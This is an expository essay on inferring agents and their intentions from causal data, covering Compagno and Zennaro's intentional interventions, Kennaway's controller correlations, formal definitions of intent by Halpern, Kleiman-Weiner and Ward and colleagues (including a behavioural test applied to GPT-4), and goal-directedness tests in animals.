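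Compagno and Zennaro turn this pattern into a test for agents. They first need a model in which an act can depend on one of its own effects. Drawing an arrow from temperature to heater would create a loop, because the heater already affects the temperature. Separating the temperature before the act from the temperature after it would avoid the loop, but they want a method that also works on records without dates. They therefore let the act depend on what the effect would have been if nobody had acted, and call this operation an *intentional intervention*. If an agent sets the heater H by a rule f to influence the temperature T, they write the operation as do\*(H\* = f(T)).

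1. Start with the causal model of the room without an agent. Suppose that the temperature, left alone, would have a certain value T, and infer what the outside influences must then be like.
2. Copy every variable. The copies, marked with a star, share the outside influences of the originals, so the weather is the same in both.
3. In the copy, delete the heater's equation and let the agent's rule set the heater instead: H\* = f(T). The T in this rule is the temperature in the original, where nobody intervened.

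The resulting pair is a *structural final model*. The observer sees only the starred copies, and the originals describe events that didn't happen. In an ordinary counterfactual, by contrast, the original is the observed world and the copy is the imagined one. The model has no loops because arrows between originals and copies run only from the originals to the copies.

On a bad day, for example, the heater would have stayed off and the room would have been cold, so T = 0. The occupant foresees this and switches the heater on, and the observer records H\* = 1 and T\* = 1. The weather matters to her only through her forecast of the temperature. Compagno and Zennaro insist on this, since people may turn on the heating because they expect to be cold, without looking outside.

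The construction depends on both assumptions mentioned earlier. The agent has to act faster than outside conditions change, because otherwise the weather could differ between the two halves of the model. If the sun can come out while she is walking to the heater, she can't rely on her forecast. She also has to know the true causal graph, so that her rule can serve her goal. Compagno and Zennaro say that this second assumption excludes someone who misjudges the weather and heats a room that would have been warm anyway. As stated, it doesn't exclude her, because she may know that the weather affects the room and still be wrong about this afternoon's weather. The construction requires her to know the value of T as well as the graph. She doesn't have to be sensible, though, because the rule f can be any function, and Compagno and Zennaro would accept evidence that somebody smokes in order to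 damage their lungs.

In the final model, heater and weather have a connection that the agentless graph lacks:

H\* ← T ← W ← U → W\*

Here W is the weather and U is whatever determines it. No collider blocks this path, so H\* and W\* can depend on each other in this graph. According to Proposition 2 of the paper, if an agent acts on one parent of a simple collider, an observer can detect this as a violation of the Markov condition in the agentless graph.

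The proof establishes a little less, because it starts from data that already contain such a violation and shows that the final model accounts for them. It doesn't show that every such agent produces a violation, and some don't. For example, a contrary occupant might turn the heater on whenever the room would have been warm, and off whenever it would have been cold or hot. If the heater, left to itself, is on at random half the time, she will have it on for half of the days with bad weather and half of the days with good weather. Heater and weather remain independent, even though she responds only to the temperature.

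### A simulated agent that leaves the room cold

Compagno and Zennaro tried the test on simulated data. Bad and good weather are equally likely, the heater is on at random half the time when there is no agent, and the temperature is the sum of the two plus negligible noise. They drew 10,000 samples and used a standard significance test, which at that sample size detects a dependence when the correlation exceeds about 0.02 in either direction. Without an agent, the test detected no dependence between heater and weather. They then added an agent that switches the heater on if the temperature would be below 0.5 and off otherwise, and the test detected a dependence.

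The test did detect the agent, but the agent doesn't do what one would expect. There are four equally likely cases.

| Weather | Heater left alone | Room left alone | Heater set by the rule | Resulting room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | off | cold | on | warm |
| Bad | on | warm | off | cold |
| Good | off | warm | off | warm |
| Good | on | hot | off | warm |

In the second case the room would have been warm because the heater was already running. The rule treats this as "no action needed", but its way of taking no action is to switch the heater off, and the room goes cold. This happens a quarter of the time. The heater ends up on in a quarter of all cases and never in good weather, so its covariance with good weather is 0 − ¼ × ½ = −⅛, and the correlation is

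−⅛ ÷ (√(3/16) × ½) ≈ −0.58.

A perfect controller would have produced a correlation of −1. No rule based only on the temperature can do this here, because the room would be equally warm in the second and third cases, but the heater must be on in one and off in the other. If the heater stays off until somebody switches it on, the same rule keeps the room warm every day and the correlation is −1.

A correlation of −0.58 is easily detectable in 10,000 samples, and usually in a few dozen. But the record contains cold rooms, which refute "exactly warm" and "never cold", and high bills, which refute "low bill". Of the four goals in Compagno's earlier example, only "never hot" is consistent with the record, although the rule was supposed to represent somebody warming a cold room. An investigator could therefore correctly detect this agent but attribute the wrong goal to it.

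The appendix that reports the simulation also lists H\* and W\* as separated in the final graph, which would make them independent. This contradicts the route shown above and the proof of Proposition 2. It looks like a mistake, since the simulated data agree with the proof.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

Inferring an agent from an unexpected dependence is only as justified as the observer's grounds for ruling out other explanations. A heater's output, for example, can vary with the weather for many reasons that don't involve an agent.

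If a thermostat replaced the occupant who controls a room's temperature, the records would stay the same. In *A Counterfactual View of Intention*, Compagno accepts that his models can describe a thermostat as if it intended the temperature of the room. Rosenblueth and his colleagues would not have seen this as an objection, but the correlation in the records is not enough to show whether a person is at home. Comparing how well models of agents and models of mechanical devices predict the records can help, but only where the two kinds of model predict different things.

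A hidden common cause can do the same. Suppose a timer keeps the heater on for the winter half of the year and off for the summer half, and the weather is good on 20% of winter days and 80% of summer days. Nothing in the house responds to the temperature, yet the correlation between heater and good weather is −0.6, slightly stronger than in the simulation, and the room is warm on 80% of days. The standard remedy, which Compagno also describes, is to hold the common cause fixed, here by comparing days within a season. Within a season the timer never changes the heater, whereas an occupant would still adjust it to the weather. But this remedy works only for common causes that someone has thought of and recorded.

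Hidden causes can also mislead an observer about which variables an agent affects. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026), which concerns AI systems that learn by trial and error, gives a simple construction. A hidden variable C influences both the action a and a bystander variable d, while the action influences a state s:

a = C + noise, d = C + noise, s = βa + noise.

Let C have a variance of 1, the noise in a and d a variance of 0.25 and the noise in s a variance of 1, and let β be 0.5. The action then has a correlation of 0.8 with d and only 0.49 with s. An observer who searched for the agent's goal among the variables that move with its actions might well settle on d, which the agent can't influence. More data would not help, since 0.8 and 0.49 are the true correlations. In the paper's harder test settings, systems that selected variables by observation performed little better than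 chance, while the method that intervened did not show this drop in performance.

Selective records can also make a random process look goal-directed. Suppose a hotel's heater switches on and off at random, guests complain when their room is cold or hot, and the hotel keeps data only for nights without complaints. The room was warm on every recorded night, so the heater was on in bad weather and off in good weather, and the correlation between heater and weather is −1. An occupant who kept the room exactly warm would produce identical records. By discarding the other nights, the hotel has conditioned on a collider, the room's temperature, as a statistician might do deliberately.

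Finally, the graph may be wrong. Some heating systems have an outdoor sensor and switch on when it gets cold outside, which puts an arrow from weather to heater. Compagno's 2023 paper constructs a purely causal model of this kind, with no intention in it, that allows the same two states as an agent who wants the room exactly warm. He objects that "the heating is on because the weather is bad" doesn't answer the question of why somebody turned it on. That is true, but it doesn't help anyone find out from the records whether somebody did. The records would help if they included a day when something else, such as a crowded party, heated the room in bad weather. A person who wanted the room warm would then leave the heater off, while a heater controlled by an outdoor sensor would come on.

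### Agents that leave no trace

Compagno and Zennaro consider one agent who sets the heater exactly as it would have been anyway, and another who sets it at random, perhaps to hide. With the random agent, the heater and the weather stay independent. An observer might still detect this agent if it changes how often the heater is on, say from 30% of days to 50%, but only if the observer knows the earlier figure.

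A more ordinary case than either of these is an occupant who only wants a low bill. She keeps the heater off whatever the weather, so its setting never varies with anything. Her goal is on the list and every day's record is compatible with it, but a broken heater or an empty house would produce the same records. Compagno and Zennaro call tests of this kind incomplete but sound, meaning that a violation is enough to flag an agent. The thermostat and the timer show that even the soundness holds only for someone who already knows that the graph is right and that there is no hidden cause.

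### How good control hides what it controls

If an occupant uses a heater to keep her room at exactly the temperature she wants, the temperature never changes, so it isn't correlated with anything. Her heating bill, which she doesn't care about, is perfectly correlated with how much she uses the heater. An observer who looked for her goal among the effects that vary with her heater use would mistakenly choose the bill.

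This is a general feature of control systems. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a very simple controller that keeps a variable P at a reference value R in spite of a disturbance D, by adjusting its output O:

dO/dt = k(R − P), P = O + D.

In a heated room, P would be the temperature relative to the desired one, O the heater and D the weather. Kennaway set R to 0 and k to 100, so the controller settled in about a hundredth of a second, and he varied D randomly on a timescale of about a second. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, he found these correlations.

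| Pair | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and controlled variable | yes | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled variable | yes | 0.043 |
| Output and disturbance | no | −0.999 |

Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero. By that standard, P is not correlated with the disturbance or the output, although it is directly linked to both. The disturbance and the output are the only pair without a direct link, since the output responds to the disturbance only through P, yet they are almost perfectly correlated.

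The reason is short. With R at 0, the first equation makes P equal to −(1/k) dO/dt, so the controlled variable is proportional to the *rate of change* of the output. Over any period in which O ends where it began,

∫ O (dO/dt) dt = change in ½O² = 0,

and therefore O and P have no correlation, however long the run. Since P = O + D, it follows that the covariance of O and D is −Var(O), and that their correlation is −σ(O)/σ(D), where σ is the standard deviation. A good controller cancels nearly all of the disturbance, which makes O and D about equally variable and brings the correlation close to −1.

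The formula also explains why the agent has to respond faster than its surroundings change. Kennaway repeated his simulations with disturbances that changed ten times as fast as the controller could settle, and found completely different correlations. When a controller can't keep up, its adjustments are small compared with the disturbance, so σ(O)/σ(D) is small and the dependence that would have revealed the controller weakens.

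Algorithms that learn causal graphs from data usually assume *faithfulness*, which means that causally connected variables will be correlated unless the graph's structure rules it out. Control systems that work well violate this assumption. Compagno and Zennaro's test avoids the problem because it looks for a dependence between heater and weather, which good control strengthens. The test should also tolerate incomplete records. When Kennaway concealed a tenth of the disturbance's variance, the output still had a correlation of −0.947 with the part he measured.

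But the observer needs the agentless graph first, and she can't get it from the same records. In a perfectly controlled room, an algorithm run on those records would find that heater and weather are correlated and that temperature is uncorrelated with either. If she adopted that graph, it would already contain the connection between heater and weather, so there would be no violation to attribute to an agent. She has to learn how the room works from another source, such as the heater's manual or data from before anyone moved in.

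*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) addresses the same difficulty in AI systems that learn from recordings of experts. If an expert always does the same thing in the same situation, we can't use the recordings to separate how the world works from what the expert wanted. The paper proposes replacing a proportion σ of the expert's choices with random ones. In the heated room, if a coin toss decided the heater's state on 10% of days, the heater would be in the wrong state on about 5% of days, and the room would be too cold or too hot. Those days would show how the heater and the weather affect the room's temperature. Choosing actions at random is an experiment, but an occupant who sometimes forgot the heater would provide the same information without one.

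Steadiness is a better clue to the goal than correlation. If a variable is much steadier than its causes would lead us to expect, it is a good candidate for what an agent is controlling. If the heater and the weather were independent, the variance of the temperature would be ¼ + ¼ = ½, and under perfect control it is zero. In Kennaway's run, P varied only about one twenty-third as much as the disturbance acting on it.

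A quantity that stays steady is only a candidate for a goal, since things can be steady without any controller, as a picture is when it hangs on a nail. Blom and Mooij (2021), in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, analyse a bathtub with a running tap and an open drain. If the drain gets wider, more water flows out at first. Then the level falls, which lowers the pressure at the drain, and the outflow declines until it again equals the inflow. The outflow returns to its old value whatever the size of the drain, but the water level changes, so that doubling the size of the drain halves the depth. By the standards of persistence in the previous section, the bathtub appears to aim at a certain outflow, but no part of it senses the outflow or compares it with a target. Blom and Mooij also analyse a model of a viral infection in which the number of infected cells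 returns to its old value after a change in the supply of cells that the virus can infect.

Somebody who watches the outflow while the drain changes can see the flow rise and then return to its earlier rate. Records made only after the water has settled miss this change, so Blom and Mooij's method needs background knowledge and an intervention on a known part of the system to recognise this kind of adaptation from them. They think unnoticed adaptation may explain why algorithms applied to data on signalling proteins in cells sometimes draw causal arrows in the opposite direction to what biologists expect.

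Correlations distinguish Kennaway's controller from a marble in a bowl. If something pushes the marble with a slowly varying force, its displacement and the force pulling it back are both proportional to the push, so the two are strongly correlated. The corresponding quantities in Kennaway's controller, P and O, are uncorrelated. But correlations don't distinguish the marble from the motorised cart of the previous section. The cart's motor pushes back in proportion to the cart's distance from the mark, so a steady push leaves the cart displaced too.

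An observer may also be measuring the wrong variable. Kennaway gives the example of a candle placed near a room thermostat. The thermostat stays at its set temperature, the furnace runs less, and the rest of the room gets colder. The thermostat senses only its own temperature and can't distinguish a candle from a crowd of guests or a warm day, but somebody who noticed that the furnace slows down whenever a candle is burning might look for a candle detector. If the observer's thermometer hangs on the far wall, the drop in temperature there refutes the claim that the system keeps the room at a constant temperature, but not the claim that it keeps the thermostat at one. Without a candle, the two claims predict the same readings, so years of records could fit both.

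## Which experiment shows what an agent is acting for?

An experimenter can investigate what a thermostat controls by lighting a candle beside it, without waiting for someone else to leave one there. Experiments also help with Compagno's fundamental problem, that a complete list of an act's effects doesn't show which one the agent was aiming for. An experimenter can remove one effect, leave the others in place, and see whether the agent still acts.

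### Interfering with the effects of sport

Compagno's name for this is *interference*, and his main example is sport. In his causal graph, sport makes people lose weight, losing weight makes them fit, and being fit makes them live longer. Sport also wins them medals, by a separate route:

medals ← sport → weight loss → fitness → longer life

Interference tests whether people practise sport to win medals by stopping them from winning and measuring how much they practise. An ordinary causal experiment would instead stop them from practising and count their medals. Ideally, the experimenter randomly assigns athletes to two groups and bars one from competitions. If people train for medals, announcing the ban in advance will reduce that group's training.

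Suppose the hypothesis is that people practise sport to be fit. Medals are a *parallel* effect, on another branch of the graph. Compagno would test whether they are also a purpose by banning people from competing. A longer life is a *further* effect, which comes after fitness. He would test it by making people smoke, so that they become fit without living longer. If people practise less sport under either condition, fitness isn't their only purpose.

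Weight loss needs a different test because it is a *mediating* effect, which lies between sport and fitness. In this graph, preventing weight loss also prevents fitness, so people would give up sport whichever of the two they wanted. Compagno therefore imagines preventing fitness instead, by imposing a diet without protein on which people who train still lose weight but don't become fit. If they keep training as much as before, they weren't training for fitness or anything it leads to, and the investigator should consider weight loss as the goal.

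The table shows what somebody with exactly one of these goals would do.

| Her goal | No weight loss possible | No fitness possible | No longer life possible | No medals possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To lose weight | stops | continues | continues | continues |
| To be fit | stops | stops | continues | continues |
| To live longer | stops | stops | stops | continues |
| To win medals | continues | continues | continues | stops |

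Blocking an effect also blocks whatever it leads to, but nothing that comes before it, so her goal is the last effect in the chain whose removal makes her stop. People who train to live longer would also give up sport if they couldn't become fit. Giving it up therefore proves that they did it for fitness, as Compagno writes, only if the smoking test has already ruled out longer life as the goal.

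Real manipulations are also less precise than a causal graph suggests, because they change several things at once. Smoking makes it harder to run, so people forced to smoke might train less even if they don't care how long they live. A ban on competing takes away the travel, the teammates and the applause as well as the medals. Letting people compete without awarding medals would be a cleaner test. Where nobody can run an experiment, Compagno suggests comparing people who enter competitions with people who don't, and adjusting for common causes such as age. But people choose whether to compete, and those who train without competing may be the ones who never cared about medals.

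### A protocol for smokers

Compagno and Zennaro state interference as a theorem and present it as a protocol "to falsify teleological statements". Their example is a fork in which smoking both gives pleasure and damages the lungs. They assume that the investigator knows the graph, that the smoker is smoking intentionally, and that the decision to smoke depends on only one of the two effects. According to their Proposition 3, the investigator can find out which one by intervening on the effects.

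The proof uses the paired model described in the previous section, in which the act depends on what an effect would have been without the act. Suppose the smoker follows a rule f that depends on pleasure. Fixing the amount of lung damage changes nothing that the rule depends on, so people smoke as often as before, whatever level of damage the investigator chooses. If she fixes the amount of pleasure, the rule uses her value instead of the natural one, and at least two values will produce different amounts of smoking. The proof assumes that f isn't constant, because someone who smoked whatever happened would appear indifferent to both effects.

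In the simulation, the smoking variable S is 1 or 0 with equal probability when no agent intervenes. Pleasure P and damage D are

P = 1 + 0.5S + noise, D = 0.3S + noise,

where each noise term is an independent standard normal variable. The agent smokes if P would exceed 1. When S is 0, this happens if the noise in P is above 0, which has probability 0.5. When S is 1, the noise only has to be above −0.5, which has probability 0.69. The agent therefore smokes with probability

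½ × 0.50 + ½ × 0.69 ≈ 0.60.

Fixing damage at zero leaves this at 0.60, while fixing pleasure at zero lowers it to 0, because zero never exceeds 1. The hypothesis that this agent smokes to damage its lungs predicts the opposite, so the experiment refutes it.

But the experiment shows only that pleasure matters to the agent, not whether the agent wants more or less of it. An agent with the opposite rule, which smokes if P would *not* exceed 1, also responds to this manipulation.

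| Rule | No manipulation | Damage fixed at 0 | Pleasure fixed at 0 | Pleasure fixed at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke if pleasure would exceed 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 1 |
| Smoke if pleasure would not exceed 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |

It isn't even obvious which of these agents is seeking pleasure. In the heater simulation, the agent turned on the heater when the room would otherwise have been cold. By analogy, someone who smokes for pleasure should smoke when pleasure would otherwise be low, but the agent in the smoking simulation smokes when pleasure would have been high anyway.

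Compagno and Zennaro say in their introduction that people wouldn't smoke if they got no pleasure from it, and the simulation should presumably represent this. A rule that depends only on P can't, because P = 0 whenever the smoker has no pleasure now, whether or not a cigarette would give them some. The heater rule has the same defect. If the room stayed cold whatever the heater did, the simulated occupant would leave the heater on all the time.

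### Blocking an end and supplying it

According to Anscombe, you can contradict an intention by saying that the action won't achieve its end or that the end will come about anyway. These suggest two different experiments. An experimenter can *block* the end, for example by banning athletes from competing, or *supply* it. Compagno proposes supplying it in *A Counterfactual View of Intention*. To test whether people light fires for heat, he would watch them in summer, when their homes are already warm. To check that light isn't the purpose, he would compare bright rooms with dark ones.

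A person who wants only heat should leave the fireplace alone both when the fire can't warm the room and when the room is warm already, since a fire makes no difference to the heat in either case. The same reasoning works for an act with several effects. Let v₁, v₂, … vₙ be what each effect is worth to the agent, with costs as negative numbers, and suppose for simplicity that these values add up. The agent acts if

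v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ > 0.

If effect 1 is blocked, it doesn't occur whether or not the agent acts, and if it is supplied, it occurs either way. In both cases, v₁ drops out of the comparison, so the agent now acts only if the remaining values add up to more than zero.

In practice the two experiments can give different results. A customer whose coin produces no coffee may try a second coin before giving up, whereas a customer who has just received a free coffee probably won't. So blocking an end can increase the behaviour for a while. Supplying an end fails when the agent wants to bring it about herself. A mountaineer who turns down a helicopter ride to the summit may still be climbing in order to reach it, and an athlete who gets a medal in the post will probably keep training. For such goals blocking is the better test. (Psychologists who work with animals often use a third method, outcome devaluation,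 which makes a reward less attractive without removing it.)

### Formal definitions of intention

The best-known formal definitions rely on supplying the end. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, assume that an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility (the average value of its outcomes, weighted by the probabilities the agent gives them). Write EU(a) for the expected utility of an action a. The agent *intends to affect* a set of variables O by doing a if there is a set O′, containing O, such that

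EU(a) ≤ EU(b, with O′ set to the values a would give it)

for some alternative action b, and no smaller part of O′ satisfies the same inequality. Once the agent can have these effects without doing a, another action is at least as good. The investigator has to specify which alternatives to consider, and they call this list the *reference set*.

This identifies the variables an agent intends to affect, so they add a condition about values. Of the values the agent thinks *a* might produce, it intends the one with the highest expected utility. Suppose a doctor removes part of a cancer patient's lung, knowing that the operation may be fatal, and the patient dies. The doctor intended to affect whether the patient lived, but didn't intend the death. Unlike Proposition 3, this condition distinguishes someone who seeks pleasure from someone who avoids it, but applying it requires knowing the agent's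 utilities, which an investigator usually doesn't.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Ward, MacDermott and colleagues found a problem with the condition about values. They imagine an algorithm that recommends videos and whose goal is to keep people watching. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best possible outcome for the algorithm, though it can't make anyone fall asleep. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the algorithm intends only this outcome, and not the ordinary viewing its recommendations bring about. Ward and colleagues instead ask, for each outcome and each set of circumstances, whether guaranteeing the outcome would make another policy just as good. An outcome that would have happened whatever the agent did fails this test. They prove that if an agent intends an outcome, its decision is a cause of that outcome in the agent's own model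 of the world.

Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, which doesn't require knowing the agent's utilities. The experimenter guarantees the outcome that the agent's current policy produces and checks whether the agent then changes its policy. If it does, it intended the outcome, provided again that no smaller set of guarantees would have made it change. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that chooses the best policy under every manipulation and switches from its old policy when an alternative is equally good.

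Half of the proof is short. Guaranteeing the outcomes that a policy already produces doesn't change what that policy is worth. So if an agent that always chooses the best policy abandons its old one when those outcomes are guaranteed, the new policy must be worth at least as much as the old one was, which is what the version with utilities requires.

Few real agents always choose the best policy, and Compagno objects to definitions that start from an ideal of rational choice instead of from what people do. Without an assumption about rationality, an experiment can show which effects an agent responds to, but it may not show what the agent wants, as in the example of the two smokers. If the agent is roughly rational, the direction of its response also shows what it wants.

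### Costs that the agent avoids

People respond to the unwanted effects of their actions as well as to their goals. A smoker who learns that cigarettes no longer cause any damage may well smoke more, so a test that checks only for a change in behaviour will show that damage matters to her. It would be absurd to conclude that she smoked for the sake of the damage.

The table uses invented figures to show how to avoid the mistake. It gives what it is worth to a woman to smoke no cigarettes, ten or twenty a day. In one of the last two columns, an experimenter guarantees the harm that ten cigarettes would bring, and in the other, the pleasure.

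| Cigarettes a day | Pleasure | Harm | Pleasure minus harm | With harm fixed at 3 | With pleasure fixed at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6 |
| Ten | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Twenty | 9 | 8 | 1 | 6 | −2 |

She normally smokes ten cigarettes. If the pleasure is guaranteed whether or not she smokes, she stops, and if the harm is guaranteed, she smokes twenty. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies that she intends both the pleasure and the harm, because guaranteeing either one changes her policy, even though she smokes less in the first case and more in the second.

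Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's reference set explains this. Compared with not smoking, ten cigarettes pass the test for pleasure (6 is at least 3) and fail it for harm (−3 is less than 3). Compared with twenty, they pass it for harm and fail it for pleasure. So she smokes in order to get pleasure, and she stops at ten in order to limit the harm. These explanations answer different questions, why she smokes at all and why she doesn't smoke more.

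One of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples has the same structure. A man can save two people and ruin his new shoes, save a third person and keep the shoes clean, or do nothing. He values each life at 10 and the shoes at 10.5, and subtracts 1 for the trouble of any rescue. Saving two people is therefore worth 8.5 and saving one is worth 9, so he saves one. If we compare this only with doing nothing, he counts as intending only to save that person. If we also compare it with saving two, he counts as intending to spare his shoes as well. To expose this motive, an experimenter would have to protect the shoes while keeping both rescues possible.

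The objection about costs therefore has a good reply, provided that the agent is roughly rational and can do more of the behaviour as well as less. Someone who already smokes as much as she can won't change how much she smokes when the harm is removed. The experimenter would then fail to detect that the harm is a cost, but wouldn't mistake it for an end.

*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) quotes another criterion, on which an agent intends the effects without which she would consider her action a failure. A smoker whose lungs stayed healthy wouldn't think her smoking had failed. The criterion separates ends from side effects without comparing alternatives, but it requires knowing how the agent would judge the result. Her later behaviour may help to show this, since people often repeat an action they think has failed.

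The law sometimes holds people to have intended effects that they merely foresaw. A standard example of this *oblique* intent is a man who blows up an aeroplane for the insurance money, knowing that the passengers will die. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) adapts Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's approach to such cases. The relevant evidence concerns what the man knew. Interference can't detect oblique intent, because he would plant the bomb whether or not there were passengers on board.

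### Several ends at once

An agent with two good reasons for an action may carry on when it loses one of them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe Louis, who plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are about to have lunch. Each death is worth 50 to him. If either of them were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other. Testing each death separately would therefore suggest that he intends neither.

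This is why their definition considers sets of effects. Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb if both deaths were guaranteed, but he would still have a reason if only one were. The two deaths together are therefore a minimal set, and he intends both. Minimality also excludes irrelevant effects. If Louis wanted only Rufus dead, guaranteeing both deaths would stop him, but so would guaranteeing Rufus's death alone.

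Removing an agent's reasons one at a time may reveal none of them, even when no single reason is sufficient. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the money is worth 6. If an experimenter removes any one benefit, the other two are worth 8 and she still gives. If he removes any two, the remaining one is worth only 4 and she stops. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so she intends all three. She also gets the charity's newsletter, but she doesn't intend it because it belongs to no minimal set of outcomes whose removal would stop her giving.

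A test that finds no change therefore can't rule out that an effect was one of the agent's reasons. If Alice still gives after the government abolishes the deduction, she wasn't giving *only* for the deduction and didn't need it, but it may still have been one of her reasons. Compagno accepts that an agent can intend several effects and disagrees with Davidson, who, on Compagno's reading, thought that each action has exactly one primary reason. But Proposition 3 covers only agents with a single target, and Compagno and Zennaro leave agents with several targets to future work.

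Testing sets of effects can still miss one of an agent's goals when another effect leads to it. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a student can study, which lowers her utility by 1, and get good grades, worth 10. The grades will also get her a job, worth another 10, so studying is worth 19. If someone guarantees her the job, she still studies for the grades. If someone guarantees her the grades, the job follows, and she stops studying because she gets 20 without it. Since guaranteeing the grades is enough to make her stop, the minimality condition leaves out the job, although she would have studied for the job alone.

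This is the mediator problem from the sport example again. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner address it by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring, separate from the grades. The accomplishment and the job are then on different branches, and together they form a minimal set. Ward and colleagues keep the minimality condition, so their definition seems to need the same remedy. An experimenter could separate the accomplishment from the job by guaranteeing the student good grades on a transcript that no employer will see. The student would keep studying for the job. If she were sure only of the job, she would keep studying for the grades, and if she were sure of both, she would stop.

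Sometimes two outcomes can't be separated this way. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can divert it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man, whose body will stop it. If the causal model has one variable for the collision and another for the man's death, the bystander intends the collision but not his death. If a single variable stands for both, she intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intentions depend on the choice of model. An experiment could settle the matter only if the man could be hit and survive.

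### The number of combinations

An act with n effects has 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of effects to test. For ten effects that is 1,023, and for twenty more than a million. Compagno and Zennaro admit that testing every combination doesn't scale, and Ward and colleagues call it infeasible in practice. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that deciding what an agent intends, even with full knowledge of its utilities, belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe are harder than NP-complete problems.

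They also offer a reply, which is that an agent usually cares about only a few outcomes. If no minimal set has more than three members, then twenty effects require

20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,350

tests. A computer can easily manage this many, but an experimenter with human subjects can't.

The experimenter can often avoid trying a million combinations by working backwards. Suppose she has already set aside the effects the agent would rather avoid, leaving twenty that the agent would welcome or ignore. She first guarantees all twenty at once. If the agent stops acting, she withdraws the guarantees one at a time, restoring any whose withdrawal makes the agent start again. After 21 experiments, the guarantees still in place form a minimal set, and the agent intends every effect in it. The method finds only one such set, and Alice had three, so the experimenter may need to repeat it in a different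 order to find the rest.

### Agents that don't know what has changed

Suppose a manufacturer secretly makes cigarettes that don't damage the lungs. People who had been cutting down for their health would keep cutting down, because they wouldn't know anything had changed. If the manufacturer secretly removed the pleasure instead, smokers would notice at the first cigarette. So when people respond to the removal of the pleasure but not of the damage, the difference may reflect what they can perceive rather than what they smoke for.

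This can't happen in Compagno and Zennaro's model, where the agent's rule receives the true value of whichever effect it depends on. They say that for complicated systems one would have to take the agent's knowledge into account, and refer to Halpern and Friedenberg (2025), in *Intents in Actions*. The earlier definitions already allow for some ignorance, because they evaluate an agent's options by its own beliefs. In a standard example, a man driving to his uncle's house to murder him loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He didn't intend to kill his uncle by running him over, because he had no idea who the pedestrian was. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), Hal Ashton likewise requires an agent to foresee a result in order to intend it, but not to succeed in bringing it about.

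The experimenter can tell the agent about the manipulation and check that it has understood, for example by asking the smokers what the new cigarettes do to their lungs. If they believe that the damage is gone and smoke the same amount as before, that is much better evidence that damage played no part in their decision. The experimenter has to change the agent's belief about the effect, so changing the effect itself is useful only if the agent finds out.

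But an announcement may change more than that one belief. Ward and colleagues tried their behavioural test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call the emergency services. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 answered the question about aspirin. By the behavioural definition, it had intended to get the user to seek help. In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", it refused. By the same definition, GPT-4 had translated the instructions to teach the user how to make explosives.

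Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have known all along, and the added sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. As a control, the experimenter could name the explosive without saying that the user already knows how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, its refusal in the original test would not be evidence that it had wanted to teach anyone.

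## How are goals tested in animals?

To change what a rat believes, for example to teach it that its food will now make it ill, an experimenter has to give it the right experiences and then work out from its behaviour what it learned. Psychologists have spent more than forty years refining ways to do this for one act, pressing a lever for food. They use "goal-directed" more narrowly than the engineers of the 1940s did. In the debate about animals, Okasha notes, the term means roughly that the behaviour results from a mental representation of the goal.

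### Why approaching food isn't enough

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson set two conditions for calling an animal's action intentional, meaning that a belief and a desire together produce it. The action must depend on the animal's knowledge that it causes the outcome, and on what the outcome is currently worth to the animal. Heyes and Dickinson defended these conditions against critics in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995). They argued that people explain things by beliefs and desires so readily that somebody has to specify when such explanations are unacceptable. Otherwise, people could use them even to explain why sunflowers turn towards the light.

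A hungry chick that runs to a bowl of food seems to meet both conditions. The American psychologist Wayne Hershberger tested this in the 1980s with a bowl that moved in the same direction as the chick, at twice its speed. When a chick walked towards the bowl at 10 centimetres a second, the bowl retreated at 20, so the chick could reach the food only by walking away and letting the bowl catch up. The chicks kept chasing the bowl, and got the food only about 30% of the time. Their running doesn't seem to have depended on knowing what it led to.

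Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that a success rate of 30% might be enough to sustain a chick's belief that approaching food leads to food. Heyes and Dickinson answered with data from a pigeon. The pigeon had begun pecking at a small visual signal that regularly came before food, although the pecks had no effect. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked, and the pecking died out. Food then followed the signal again, and the pigeon resumed pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

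If the pigeon had pecked because it believed pecking produced food, getting food *without* pecking should have weakened that belief. Instead, getting food this way brought the pecking back. The pecks depended on how well the signal predicted food, not on their effects. This is a good answer for the pigeon. It applies to the chicks only if their running works the same way, which is likely but is a further assumption.

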